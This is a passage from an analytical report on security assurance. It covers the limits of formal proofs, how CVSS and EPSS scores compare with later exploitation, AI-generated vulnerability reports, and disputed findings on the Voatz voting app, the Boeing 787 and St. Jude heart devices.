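FrodoKEM is a clearer failure of proof, because the tool had checked everything and the code was still wrong. The code matched its specification, but both used two bits per number, which is correct only at the smallest security level. The software passed its tests at that level. Only tests against known correct answers for the larger levels exposed the error.

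Bhargavan's account of HACL*, an older verified library he helped build, suggests where flaws tend to be. The project generates 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and adds 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code, which is little more than 1% of the total. Bhargavan has an interest in the method's reputation, but if he is right, someone with a week to test a verified library should spend it testing the unverified code and comparing the specification with the standard.

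### "You must do this to be secure"

A proof can show that a measure is sufficient for some purpose. People often go further and call the measure necessary, as in "You must use verified software to be secure." Herley argues that no observation can refute such a claim, because no observation can show that an unverified system is secure. Proof doesn't help either, because a proof that a measure is necessary has to start from an assumption that already contains the claim.

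As a result, the list of measures everyone must take can grow when new attacks appear, but no evidence ever removes a measure. The list can even become impossible to follow. For example, using a different password for each account is enough to stop a breach at one company from exposing accounts at another, but Herley cites a calculation that doing this for 100 accounts, with random passwords of moderate strength, requires remembering as much information as the first 1,362 digits of π.

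Even the modest claim that a measure "improves security" is hard to disprove. If people who use the measure fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can reply that it is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, that attackers currently have an easier way in, or that the attack is too rare to show up. The last reply may well be true. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see a difference.

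Herley's partial answer is to state the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. At the invented prices in the attack tree, "You must block rented phone numbers" becomes "An operator with $100 will open about 400 accounts if we accept rented numbers and about 20 if we block them." This specifies an attacker and an outcome, and the company would have to withdraw it if the operator opened 400 accounts even with rented numbers blocked. A claim about "a sufficiently determined operator" wouldn't be testable, because whenever an operator failed, someone could say that he wasn't determined enough.

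A commenter on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that programmers can guarantee that some flaws are absent, for example by using a language that prevents a program from writing past the end of its allotted memory. Adam Shostack replied that this is a precise claim that evidence can refute, unlike "No programming language is secure." Herley agreed, but added that such a guarantee still doesn't show that everyone needs it. Being wrong about that need may not matter much if the guarantee requires only a one-time verification effort, but it matters far more if two billion users have to do something.

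On his blog, Bruce Schneier thought the paper mostly right but objected that analysts can still compare the costs and benefits of different measures, though this is often "more of an art than a science". Herley also accepted this. But comparing costs requires an observable benefit to divide them by, and "being secure" can't be observed. The company can, however, work out what it pays for each of the 380 accounts that the block prevents and compare that with the cost of paying staff to remove them.

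In Böhme's routine search for counterexamples, someone finds an attack that works despite the protection, repairs both the system and the method that missed the attack, and starts again. WPA2 has roughly followed this course, from the 2005 analysis through two rounds of attacks to a model that includes what the earlier proofs left out. Herley and van Oorschot hold that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable. Böhme agrees, but thinks each counterexample brings the formal model closer to the real system.

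This is a good way to improve a proof, but it doesn't answer Herley's complaint, because each round adds a property or a countermeasure and none removes one. It also doesn't show how many attacks remain, since a year without a new one may only mean that nobody looked hard. Böhme's premise that we must assume exploitable flaws in any "sufficiently large" system is a sensible working rule, but no observation could refute it, because "sufficiently large" is as vague as "sufficiently determined" is when applied to attackers.

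### The claim and its assumptions

The social network's proof supports a claim like "In our model of the sign-up service, no phone number can open two accounts." It doesn't support "Nobody can open fake accounts in bulk." *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) is a good example of how to publish such a result, because it lists its main assumptions alongside its theorems. Together with the failures above, it suggests that anyone who relies on a proof should find these assumptions printed beside the claim:

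- The specification matches the standard or the need behind it. A person has to judge this, and readers should know who did and which tests they used.
- The attacker has only the powers listed.
- Nothing outside the model affects the property. The known omissions belong here by name, such as timing, repeated messages or the help desk. The Aeneas work verifies that its code computes the right answers, but not that the code avoids leaking secrets through timing.
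- The proof tool has checked every step except the ones listed as accepted without checking.
- The proof tool, the compiler and the processor behave as the proof requires. The Aeneas results cover two families of processor and no others.
- The programs that call the verified code use it as its specification requires.

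## Predictions scored against what attackers later did

A proof covers the attacks that are possible under its assumptions, but it doesn't show which attacks people will carry out. Researchers can study that question by comparing the danger ratings of software flaws with later attacks. Someone rates each flaw that becomes public, usually without attacking anything, and attackers then use only some of the flaws. Thousands become public every month, which gives researchers enough cases to make the comparison. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, counted 39,917 flaws that appeared between 17 March and the end of 2025 in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public list.

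### What a severity score measures

The most widely used rating is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a *base score* from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the questions. Four concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern damage to the system's secrecy, correctness and availability. The last, *scope*, is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores from 9.0 are "critical".

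Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take over the social network's help-desk tool without a password or an employee's help. The flaw gets the worst answer to every question except scope, so it scores 9.8. None of the eight questions covers whether attackers want the tool or have an easier way in. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says the base score measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. Even so, 56% of the CVSS users Wunder and colleagues surveyed use it in their risk assessments.

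Raters don't always give the same flaw the same score. Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users rate four flaws each. For a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader, about 60% said the attack was local and 40% said it came over a network, partly because they disagreed about whether to count the e-mail that delivers the file. They also split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws that tested it. Raters who consulted the official documents did better, but those with more years of experience did not. About 30% had never read the documents.

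Nine months later, 59 of the raters each rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% of them changed the severity category of at least one. Of the 118 new ratings, 51 (43%) were in a different category from before. Two of the four flaws in this second round were minor shortcomings, such as a server that reveals which software it runs, and some raters didn't regard these as vulnerabilities. The researchers had picked the other two because raters had disagreed about them more than about similar flaws. Ordinary flaws may therefore get steadier scores, but scores that depend this much on who assigns them, and when, are unlikely to match closely what attackers do.

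### Severity scores and recorded attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested the scores with a case-control study, the method used to link smoking to lung cancer. Their cases were 1,277 flaws that attackers had used, according to the security company Symantec's records. For comparison, they drew random samples from the 49,599 flaws in their copy of the NVD, choosing flaws that did the same kinds of damage as the cases, and repeated the sampling 400 times. They sampled in the same way from flaws with published demonstration code and from flaws targeted by attack kits sold on the black market. The table shows the typical sample.

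| Source of the flaws | Attacked, among those scoring 6 or more | Attacked, among those scoring below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| NVD | 48 of 960 (5%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) |
| Published demonstration code | 104 of 878 (12%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) |
| Black-market attack kits | 76 of 93 (82%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

In the NVD sample, flaws with a score of at least 6 were between three and four times as likely to be attacked as those with lower scores, yet 19 in 20 of them had no recorded attack. Of the attacked flaws, 92% scored at least 6 (the recall, which Allodi and Massacci call sensitivity). Only 24% of the unattacked flaws scored below 6 (the *specificity*), so treating a score of 6 or more as a warning would also have flagged about three-quarters of the flaws that nobody attacked.

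Knowing that criminals were selling an attack was more useful than knowing the flaw's score. Even low-scoring flaws in the attack kits had a higher attack rate than high-scoring flaws in the NVD, though the kits contained only ten low-scoring flaws.

### The base-rate calculation

A "severe" label can cover nearly all the dangerous flaws even when most of the flaws it covers are not dangerous. In an invented example, attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws. The label covers 90% of those 50 (45 flaws) and half of the other 950 (475 flaws). Attackers therefore exploit 45 of the 520 flaws labelled severe, or about 9%.

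In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of unexploited flaws that get the label, then

share of labelled flaws that attackers exploit = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. In this example, for half of the flaws labeled severe to be exploited, the label could cover only 45 of the 950 unexploited flaws, or less than 5%.

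Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* contains real figures for the rule "fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or higher". The rule covers 50.7% of the roughly 239,000 flaws that have a score, and catches 74.6% of those exploited in the following 30 days. About 6% of the flaws it covers are exploited. Per 1,000 flaws, this means:

- 507 score 7 or higher, and attackers exploit about 30 of them.
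- Since those 30 are 74.6% of all the exploited flaws, there must be about 41, which gives a base rate of 4%.
- Of the 959 unexploited flaws, 477 score 7 or higher, or half, just as in the invented example.
- Of the 493 flaws that score below 7, attackers exploit about 11, or 2%.

Attackers are therefore about three times as likely to exploit a flaw with a high score, which is a good reason to look at it first. But they exploit only about 1 in 17 of these flaws, so it would be wrong to say that they will probably exploit a given one.

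The base rate depends on what counts as exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). According to Martinuz and Ceravolo's figures, it listed about 0.3% (44 of 16,255) of the flaws from the first quarter of 2026 within 210 days of publication, and the share for 2025 was similar. The 4% above draws on much broader evidence, including malware and alerts from individual computers, and covers flaws of any age. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, an older report, found recorded exploitation for 3.7% of the flaws published since 2017.

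Even these percentages overstate the risk to a single company. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited flaws never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations.

### Microsoft's forecasts of its own flaws

Since October 2008, Microsoft, which knows its own code better than outside raters do, has published forecasts in an *Exploitability Index*. At first, it forecast whether anyone would release code to exploit a flaw within 30 days. A rating of 1 meant that reliable code was likely, 2 that unreliable code was likely, and 3 that working code was unlikely.

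In October 2008, the first month, 8 of 20 forecasts (40%) were right, according to TahawulTech. ITBusiness.ca reports that 57 of 87 (66%) were right in the first half of 2009. Much of this improvement may come from a change in how the forecasts were marked. In the first month, nine flaws were rated 2 and nobody released exploit code for any of them, but all nine forecasts counted as wrong. In 2009, such forecasts counted as right. Under the 2009 rule, the first month's score would have been 17 out of 20 (85%).

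Accuracy is a poor measure here. In the first half of 2009, all 46 flaws rated 2 or 3 had no public exploit, and neither did 30 of the 41 rated 1. Forecasting "no exploit" for every flaw would have been right 76 times out of 87, or 87% of the time, but useless. Microsoft's forecasts identified all 11 exploited flaws, with 30 false alarms. That is close to what the company wanted. Microsoft's *one month analysis exploitability index* (2008) gives its main measure of success as never rating a flaw lower than it should be.

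The release of exploit code is also only loosely related to attacks. In Kenna Security's data, 6.5% of flaws had published exploit code and 3.7% had recorded exploitation, but only 1.3% had both. Attackers had used about a fifth of the flaws with published code, and roughly two-thirds of the flaws they used had no published code on record. Microsoft has since changed the index to forecast exploitation itself, and now warns that a flaw may be reliably exploitable and still "never be exploited".

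### Forecasts that change every day

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, comes closest to answering the question that people wrongly use CVSS to answer. Each day, it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the model's inputs: the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS answers, online mentions and any published exploit code.

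Version 4 of EPSS came out in March 2025. Empirical Security, which develops the model, compared it with the rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or higher on CVSS. To catch about the same share of exploited flaws, a company using EPSS would have to fix 6% of all flaws, compared with 50.7% under the CVSS rule. Attackers exploited 47% of the flaws EPSS would select, compared with 6% of those the CVSS rule would select.

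EPSS version 5, the current version, dates from 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. The score is higher when a model ranks exploited flaws above the others. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025.

The developer made these measurements itself, and it sells support for the model. The measurements also cover flaws of every age, including many that attackers may have been using for years. It is easier to predict that an attack will continue than that one will start.

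Martinuz and Ceravolo of the University of Milan gave version 4 a harder test. They reconstructed each flaw's EPSS and CVSS scores from 30 days after publication and removed the flaws already in CISA's catalogue. They then took the top 5% by each score and counted how many CISA added over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | In the top 5% by EPSS | In the top 5% by CVSS | Possible range for CVSS |
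|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 |

The last column is there because CVSS gives so many flaws the same score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but there were only 1,678 places for them in the top 5%, so the result depended on how the researchers broke the tie. They put the earliest published first. EPSS did better in 2025 however the tie was broken. In 2026, either score could do better depending on the tie-break, and with only 11 listed flaws, this is weak evidence about which score is better.

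A random 5% would have contained about two of the 40 flaws, so the EPSS list was about eight times better than chance. But 21 of the 40 were on neither list, and fewer than 1% of the 1,919 flaws on the EPSS list were added to the catalogue. EPSS is a reasonable way to decide where to start, but it is weak evidence that a company will be attacked.

For many flaws there was hardly time to make a forecast. CISA added 132 flaws from the 2025 group to the catalogue within 210 days of publication, 70 of them in the first week.

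Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before CISA listed them, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation. This test is too strict for forecasts of rare events. If EPSS gives each of 1,000 flaws a 10% probability and attackers exploit 100 of them, the forecasts are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events given a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time, even though none of the exploited flaws had a probability above 50%.

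One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, CVE-2025-68613, had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week after publication, which already put it in the top 5%. The probability had risen to 63.8% by day 30, and CISA listed the flaw in March 2026. A company that waited for the probability to reach 50% would have lost time needlessly.

*FORGE* (2026) argues that neither CVSS nor EPSS is validated against actual exploitation attempts, and that nobody checks whether the published exploit code that feeds into EPSS works. The first criticism goes too far, because Empirical Security does score EPSS against recorded exploitation activity. The second is fair, and it means that an EPSS score may be high because somebody posted code that does not work.

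EPSS looks only forward. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose estimating the chance that attackers have already exploited a flaw. The security company Greenbone explains that the estimate accumulates a flaw's past EPSS scores. In simplified form, if the probabilities for successive 30-day periods are *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, and the periods are independent, then

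chance of past exploitation = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

A flaw with a 5% chance of being exploited in each of twelve periods has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of being exploited at least once. Adding up such chances over many flaws would give a rough idea of how many exploited ones are missing from a catalogue like CISA's. That catalogue contains confirmed cases but is often incomplete, according to Help Net Security's *NIST proposes new metric to gauge exploited vulnerabilities* (2025).

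But the result is only as accurate as the EPSS scores used to calculate it. If the true chance was 1% in each period, the result should have been 11%. Mell and Spring acknowledge that they need industry's help to measure how well the method performs, and nobody has yet scored its predictions.

### Attacks that nobody saw or that patching prevented

If nobody notices an attack, researchers count the flaw as unexploited and the prediction as a false alarm. Martinuz and Ceravolo warn that a flaw missing from CISA's catalogue may still have been exploited. Allodi and Massacci note that attacks aimed at one particular organisation are less likely to appear in a general antivirus company's records. Their results are therefore of little use to a power station or ministry that expects to be singled out.

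Unrecorded attacks make warnings look less accurate than they were, but they can also make a scoring system look better than it is. If security companies watch most closely for attacks on high-scoring flaws, they will record more of those attacks, and high scores will seem to predict exploitation partly because they drew attention to those flaws.

A prediction can also prevent the event it predicts. If a company reads that a flaw is critical and repairs it the same day, attackers find nothing to exploit and the warning is counted as a mistake. The effect is probably modest across all flaws, because most companies are slow to repair them. Cyber Security News' *NIST Proposes Security Metric to Determine Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives a typical repair rate of 16% of known flaws a month. The effect is likely to be larger for the flaws with the most alarming scores, since people repair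 those first.

The evaluator of the fake-account tool has the same difficulty. If she reports that the tool would get past the sign-up checks, and the social network changes them the next morning, the tool will fail even though she may have been right. Her prediction can be scored only if she states which version of the checks it covers.

### Reports written with AI, and the demand for a demonstration

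A vulnerability report is a prediction that developers will find a real flaw if they investigate. Anyone with a language model can now produce a plausible report in minutes without running the software, but a developer may need hours to show that it is wrong. Oscar Andersson, chief technology officer of the security company Oplane, describes the result in Help Net Security's *Reachability makes AI threat modeling worth the trust*. An engineer stops her other work to deal with a flaw that has a score of 9, then discovers that her program never uses the faulty code. After a dozen such reports, she closes the next one as soon as she sees it.

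In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest AI systems for finding flaws, so that they could secure their software. The curl project, which maintains a widely used code library, has tried the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that it found one real flaw in curl, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier AI tools.

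The base rate partly explains why only one in five findings was correct. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and people had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. When few flaws are left, even a very good tool will be wrong about most of what it reports. The maintainers remarked that there weren't many false alarms, and they had only five findings to check, which is far too few to estimate the model's error rate on other software.

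AI is also adding to the number of real flaws published. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026, and 262% more in May. It cautions that the organisations may simply have spent more on looking. Either way, somebody has to rank the new flaws. If the number of published flaws tripled and attackers exploited no more of them than before, the base rate of 4% would fall to 1.3%, and the share of high-scoring flaws that attackers exploit would fall from 6% to 2%. But attackers can use AI too, so they may exploit some of the extra flaws.

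Andersson's rule for untested reports is to accept a finding only if it comes with a demonstration that others can repeat. His company sells a tool that works this way. His example is an open-source project that let users upload files of any type and served them from the site's own address. The site restricted browsers to running scripts from that address, which made the uploads look harmless, but uploaded scripts met the restriction too. An attacker could upload a script and then an image file that loaded it, and the browser would run the script. The script then created an access key to the victim's account that kept working after she changed her password. Every line of code was correct on its own, and Andersson's team confirmed the takeover by carrying it out on a working copy.

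Andersson concedes that some design flaws are expensive to reproduce. He wants people who report such flaws to describe a concrete path and name every precondition, so that a sceptic can dispute a particular step. A careful design-level assessment contains roughly this. A rule that rejected such assessments outright would also reject real flaws whose finders couldn't afford a test.

Mythos Preview is good at writing exploits. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why it raises few false alarms, since a working exploit helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

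A demonstration needs checking too. CyberGym tests AI models on 1,507 old flaws. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash. The crash counts only if it doesn't also happen in the repaired version, because otherwise the model may have hit some other bug. The check matters because, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic reports that the best models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time when they can use any flaw. In ExploitGym, a similar test with 898 flaws, the model has to run its own code and read a secret piece of text, and another language model judges whether it used the right flaw.

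ExploitGym's standard setting also turns off the usual security protections. An exploit that succeeds there proves that the flaw is real and that someone can use it to run code. It does not prove that the exploit would get past the protections on a deployed system, so a developer who receives a working exploit should ask which protections were on when it ran.

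## Case reports: findings disputed because the real system was not tested

Unlike a program's owner, an outsider studying a voting service, airliner or pacemaker usually can't run an exploit against it with every protection switched on. The maker can therefore answer almost any finding by saying that the researcher didn't test the real system. Makers gave versions of this answer in three well-known disputes, and in each it was a good reply to some of the claims and a poor reply to others.

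### The Voatz voting app

The Boston company Voatz makes an app for voting by phone, mainly for soldiers abroad and other absentee voters. In 2018 West Virginia became the first US state to let some of its voters use it. *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain* (Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, 2020) was the first public security analysis of the app.

The three MIT researchers had Voatz's Android app and a few public documents, but none of the server's code. They decompiled the app, turning the finished program back into something close to source code, to work out what it sent to the server and what it expected in return. Then they wrote a replacement server in about 1,200 lines of code and held mock elections on it. They thought testing a running election server would raise unacceptable legal and ethical problems. When a University of Michigan researcher had studied the running app in 2018,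 Voatz reported the incident to the authorities, and the FBI investigated.

To make the app work with their own server, they had to change how it ran, and they listed the changes:

- They switched off the check by which the app recognises Voatz's server, and redirected all its connections to their own.
- They switched off its detection of malware and of phones whose built-in restrictions someone has removed.
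- They removed an extra layer of encryption from its traffic with other companies, such as the one that checks voters' identity documents, and imitated those companies' servers too.

Readers can check whether any of the changes on this list could have created the flaws. For example, none of them affects how the app puts together a vote, which matters for one of the attacks. Specter and colleagues also said they made no claims about the iPhone version.

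Specter and colleagues considered three attackers. The first has full control of a voter's phone. The researchers disabled the malware detector with four lines of code, and an attacker who did the same could see the voter's choice and then send a different vote. The attacker could also copy the app's encrypted files and find the PIN that unlocks them. The PIN always has eight digits, so there are at most 100 million possibilities, and a laptop could find the right one in about two days.

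The second attacker watches the network between the phone and the server. She can't read the encrypted vote, but its length can reveal the voter's choice because the app sends the chosen candidate's full description. In the mock election, a vote for a candidate with a short description took 1,336 bytes and a vote for one with a long description took 1,996. Specter and colleagues said they had deliberately exaggerated the difference. They also stated their assumptions that the attacker can find out what is on the ballot and that the server doesn't pad the descriptions to equal length. Even if the server does pad them, she can still tell when a voter skips a question, because the app then sends an empty list.

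The third attacker controls Voatz's server, which is the part of the system that Specter and colleagues knew least about.

### Giving the unseen parts their best case

Voatz said that it stored votes on a blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers so that nobody can secretly change an entry. Specter and colleagues had never seen the blockchain, so they assumed that it worked perfectly, with every message exchanged with the phone entered in a record that was secure, monitored and impossible to alter. They thought this unlikely, but the assumption was very favourable to Voatz.

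The attack works anyway, because the phone sends the vote to the server and has no direct contact with the blockchain. If the server holds the encryption key that it shares with the phone, whoever controls the server can decrypt the vote, replace it, and encrypt the replacement, and the blockchain then preserves the false vote.

Specter and colleagues next assumed, more favorably to Voatz, that the company keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts without revealing its keys. But the phone doesn't prove its identity when the two sides agree on a key, so an attacker on the server can impersonate the phone, agree on a key with the module, and submit any vote. They also considered a module that handles the outer layer of encryption as well. They doubted that Voatz had built the system this way, and claimed only that the server could still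 carry out some attacks.

An assessor can use the same method on any system with hidden parts:

1. She lists the parts she hasn't seen that might stop the attack.
2. She assumes that each of them works as well as it possibly could.
3. She checks whether the attack still succeeds.
4. If it does, it also succeeds against every weaker version of those parts, and she doesn't need to know which version is real. If it doesn't, she has found a barrier on which her claim depends, and she names it.

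The method fails if the system has a better defence than the best case the assessor assumed, such as a kind she never thought of. But a hidden defence can only be so good, because the system still has to do its job. Voatz's server had to accept votes from ordinary phones, and the phones didn't sign them, so a defence behind the server could not have told a true vote from a false one.

Specter and colleagues departed from the method once, when they suggested in their preprint that Microsoft or Amazon, whose data centres hosted the blockchain, might secretly add computers and outvote the others. Voatz's *A Brief Technical Analysis of Claims Made by Some Researchers from MIT* (2020) lists this claim first among the errors it alleges. The company replied that its blockchain doesn't use mining, in which computers compete and extra computing power wins, and that only approved administrators can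 add a computer. Voatz was probably right, since a later audit identified the software as Hyperledger Fabric, which doesn't use mining. The error didn't affect the server attack, which had assumed a perfect blockchain.

### Voatz's reply and the audit

Voatz published three objections on the day the preprint appeared. It said that the app was "at least 27 versions old" and had never been used in an election, that the researchers had never completed a transaction with the real servers, and that they had "fabricated an imagined version" of those servers, which in its view invalidated any claim about the whole system.

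Specter and colleagues say they used version 1.1.60 and that it was the newest on Google Play on 1 January 2020. Voatz calls 1.1.60 a test version from September 2019 and says that 1.1.88 was current when the researchers first reported their findings. The two sides therefore disagree about whether 1.1.60 was the latest public version. Later versions affect the findings only if one of them fixed a reported flaw.

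The two sides also disagree about whether the researchers contacted the live service. Specter and colleagues write that they never intentionally connected to it, but also that the servers appeared to be down when they tried an unmodified app. Voatz published part of a log that it says records the researchers' attempts to get in between 4 and 10 December 2019, and said that the server had been running for 400 days. Outsiders can't verify the log. Specter told TechTarget that the team had tried the version of the app that Voatz offers to researchers and that it failed to connect, which might explain some of the entries. None of the published findings came from the live service, so Voatz's objection needs an answer whichever side is right about the connection attempts.

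The answer came from an audit that Voatz itself had commissioned with Tusk Philanthropies, which had funded Voatz's trial elections. For *Voatz Security Assessment* (2020), Edwards, Smith and colleagues had the server code and found only two minor security-relevant changes since September 2019, neither of which made a real difference to the MIT claims. They also wrote that building a mock server is standard practice when connecting to the real one might bring legal action.

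Their reply to the second objection is too favorable to the MIT researchers. They say that the MIT paper made no claims about the integrity of votes on the server, but it made one, which they assess a few pages later. The table gives their verdicts on the six main claims.

| Claim | Unseen part that might defeat it | What Edwards and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the message reveals the vote | Padding | No padding in the app's code, though the server's code had some |
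| Someone on the network can block a vote | None | Confirmed |
| An attacker can switch off the malware detector | A separate channel that alerts the server | Confirmed: they built an app without it |
| An attacker who controls the phone can change the vote | The receipt that Voatz sends the voter | Confirmed, but the voter could notice from the receipt |
| An attacker can work out the PIN from the phone's files | None, since the files are on the phone | Confirmed |
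| Whoever controls the server can alter, reveal or discard votes | The blockchain | Confirmed, but changing a vote already cast also requires control of the blockchain |

The last row shows that the best case was generous, because Voatz kept the blockchain passwords on the same server that the attacker is assumed to control.

Edwards and colleagues hardly tested the live system either. They received a working server on the second-to-last scheduled day, shared it with other auditors, and were told not to disrupt it. Almost all of their 48 technical findings came from reading code. Fuller access to the design settled most of the dispute.

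The claim about message size is the only one the auditors did not mark as confirmed. Voatz told them it had added padding to the app. They couldn't find it, but allowed that it might be in a version they hadn't received. They still thought message sizes would almost certainly vary with the vote. In July 2020 Voatz published a log showing messages of similar size, and objected that its server would have rejected the researchers' mock ballot. Settling this would require measuring messages from the app that voters used, so "you didn't test the real system" is a fair objection here. In the published version of their paper, Specter and colleagues write that the audit confirmed all their findings, which slightly overstates its results.

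The objection also has some force against the claim that an attacker could change votes without anyone noticing. Voatz e-mails each voter a receipt and says that more than half of voters check it. If an attacker changes ten votes and each voter has an even chance of checking, the chance that nobody notices is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. This assumes that voters don't read the receipt on the phone the attacker controls, where she might be able to alter it. Receipts don't prevent an attacker from changing votes, but whether she can do so secretly depends on them.

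Voatz's chief executive didn't dispute the audit's technical details, according to Techdirt's *Cybersecurity Firm Hired By Voatz To Audit Its System Finds Voatz Is Full Of Vulnerabilities*. He called the flaws "theoretical" and said he had seen no proof that anyone had hacked Voatz. His remark about hacking concerned past attacks. There may well have been none, and the researchers hadn't claimed that there were any.

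### A federal review of something else

Press coverage of the dispute also mentioned a CISA review that seemed to favour Voatz but did not assess its app. Route Fifty's *Online voting takes another hit* (2020) reports that the CISA team spent a week on Voatz's company and cloud networks in September 2019, found no active threats and praised several of its precautions.

Voatz's *Hunt Engagement Summary* gives the purpose of such a review as finding out whether somebody has broken into a client's network. A team can do that without testing the network's defenses. The review also took place months before the MIT paper came out, so it could not have been a response to the paper. Voatz wrote the summary itself from the team's final report. Free Speech For People (2020), an advocacy group, complained to the Department of Homeland Security that the company had put the department's seal on the summary.

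Readers of a favourable review should ask which system the reviewers examined and what they were looking for. The Voatz review was reasonable evidence that no intruder was in the company's network that week, but it provided no evidence about whether an attacker could change a vote on a phone.

### The Boeing 787

In September 2018 Ruben Santamarta, a consultant at the security company IOActive, used a Google search to find part of the Boeing 787's firmware, the software built into its devices, on a public Boeing server. *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (Santamarta, 2019) presented what he had learned from the firmware, but he had no aircraft to test his findings on.

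The 787 has an open network for devices such as the passenger entertainment system and satellite links, and a separate one for the avionics, the electronics that fly the plane. A maintenance module connects to both. As in the 2014 survey of cars, the question was whether an attacker could get from the exposed side to the critical one. Santamarta described several routes, one of which went like this:

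1. The attacker takes over the entertainment system.
2. The firewall rules let her reach a file-transfer service on the maintenance module.
3. She sends the service a value that is too long for the space reserved for it. The excess overwrites nearby memory, and this lets her run her own code.
4. She uses a function that adds firewall rules without proper checks, and opens the way to the avionics network.
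5. From there she tries to load malicious firmware onto a safety-critical device, or to mislead the maintenance engineers.

Santamarta assumed the first step. He noted that, at the last step, the devices might check new firmware before accepting it. He said he couldn't assess the effect on a plane without having one, and he hoped that a capable third party would find out whether defences he couldn't see made the flaws harmless.

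Boeing replied that it had tested his scenarios in laboratories and on an airplane, and that existing defences prevented them. It also said that IOActive had examined only one part of the network, using "rudimentary tools".

Neither side gave outsiders much to check. Santamarta reported that Boeing and its supplier Honeywell had confirmed that the flawed code was in the current version, so the dispute was about whether anyone could exploit it. Boeing told him that "compiler-level" protections would prevent exploitation. A compiler, which turns source code into a finished program, can add checks, such as one that stops the program when a value has overwritten memory. These checks are part of the finished program, so anyone who has the file can look for them. Santamarta found none in his version. Boeing wouldn't say which version it had tested or whether it had added the protections later,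 and it declined his offer to help reproduce the attack.

So outsiders with the same firmware could have checked one of Boeing's statements, and everyone else had to trust Santamarta about it. No outsider could check the laboratory and airplane tests, because Boeing published neither its methods nor its results. Boeing's failure to reproduce the flaws is also hard to interpret without knowing what its engineers tried.

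In Boeing's best case, every safety-critical device rejects unauthorised firmware, the avionics network ignores other commands from the maintenance module, and the attack does not affect the flight. An assessment that did not test the aircraft cannot rule this out, so it cannot support a claim that a passenger could endanger the plane. Even so, this firmware contained memory errors, and its firewall rules let traffic from the entertainment network reach the faulty service. Boeing could fix both problems without settling the dispute about safety.

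Santamarta gave his account of the dispute in *The guy with rudimentary tools who hyped things*, a 2022 post on his blog, Reversemode. Boeing had made him sign a confidentiality agreement before it would discuss technical details, but he says that no technical discussion followed. He writes that he wanted to know why he was wrong, if he was, and that nobody ever told him. He gathered from press articles that the industry relied partly on the fact that crews can load firmware only on the ground, when some devices may be off. This is only his side of the dispute, and it is incomplete because the agreement limits what he can say in his own defence.

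Approval by the aviation regulator, the FAA, doesn't make up for the lack of a test on the real system. Santamarta quotes a study in which FAA officials said that inspectors rely on the applicant to explain the system, the safeguards and the test results, and don't search system diagrams for security problems.

In an earlier project, he did not need to test an aircraft because the barriers were described in public documents. In 2018 he found that an attacker could take over the satellite equipment on some aircraft, and suspected that the attacker could also turn the antenna into a source of dangerous radiation. He read the aviation rules on strong radio fields, did the calculations, and concluded that designers had already dealt with the danger. He then told journalists and his audience that there was no safety risk.

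### The St. Jude heart devices

In the third dispute, the researchers had real devices, but not ones implanted in patients. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, based on research by the security company MedSec. MedSec claimed that attackers could use Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that collects data from the implant, to make an implant malfunction or to drain its battery. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec was to receive part of the profit. Both companies therefore had a financial reason to exaggerate the flaws, and St. Jude had a financial reason to deny them.

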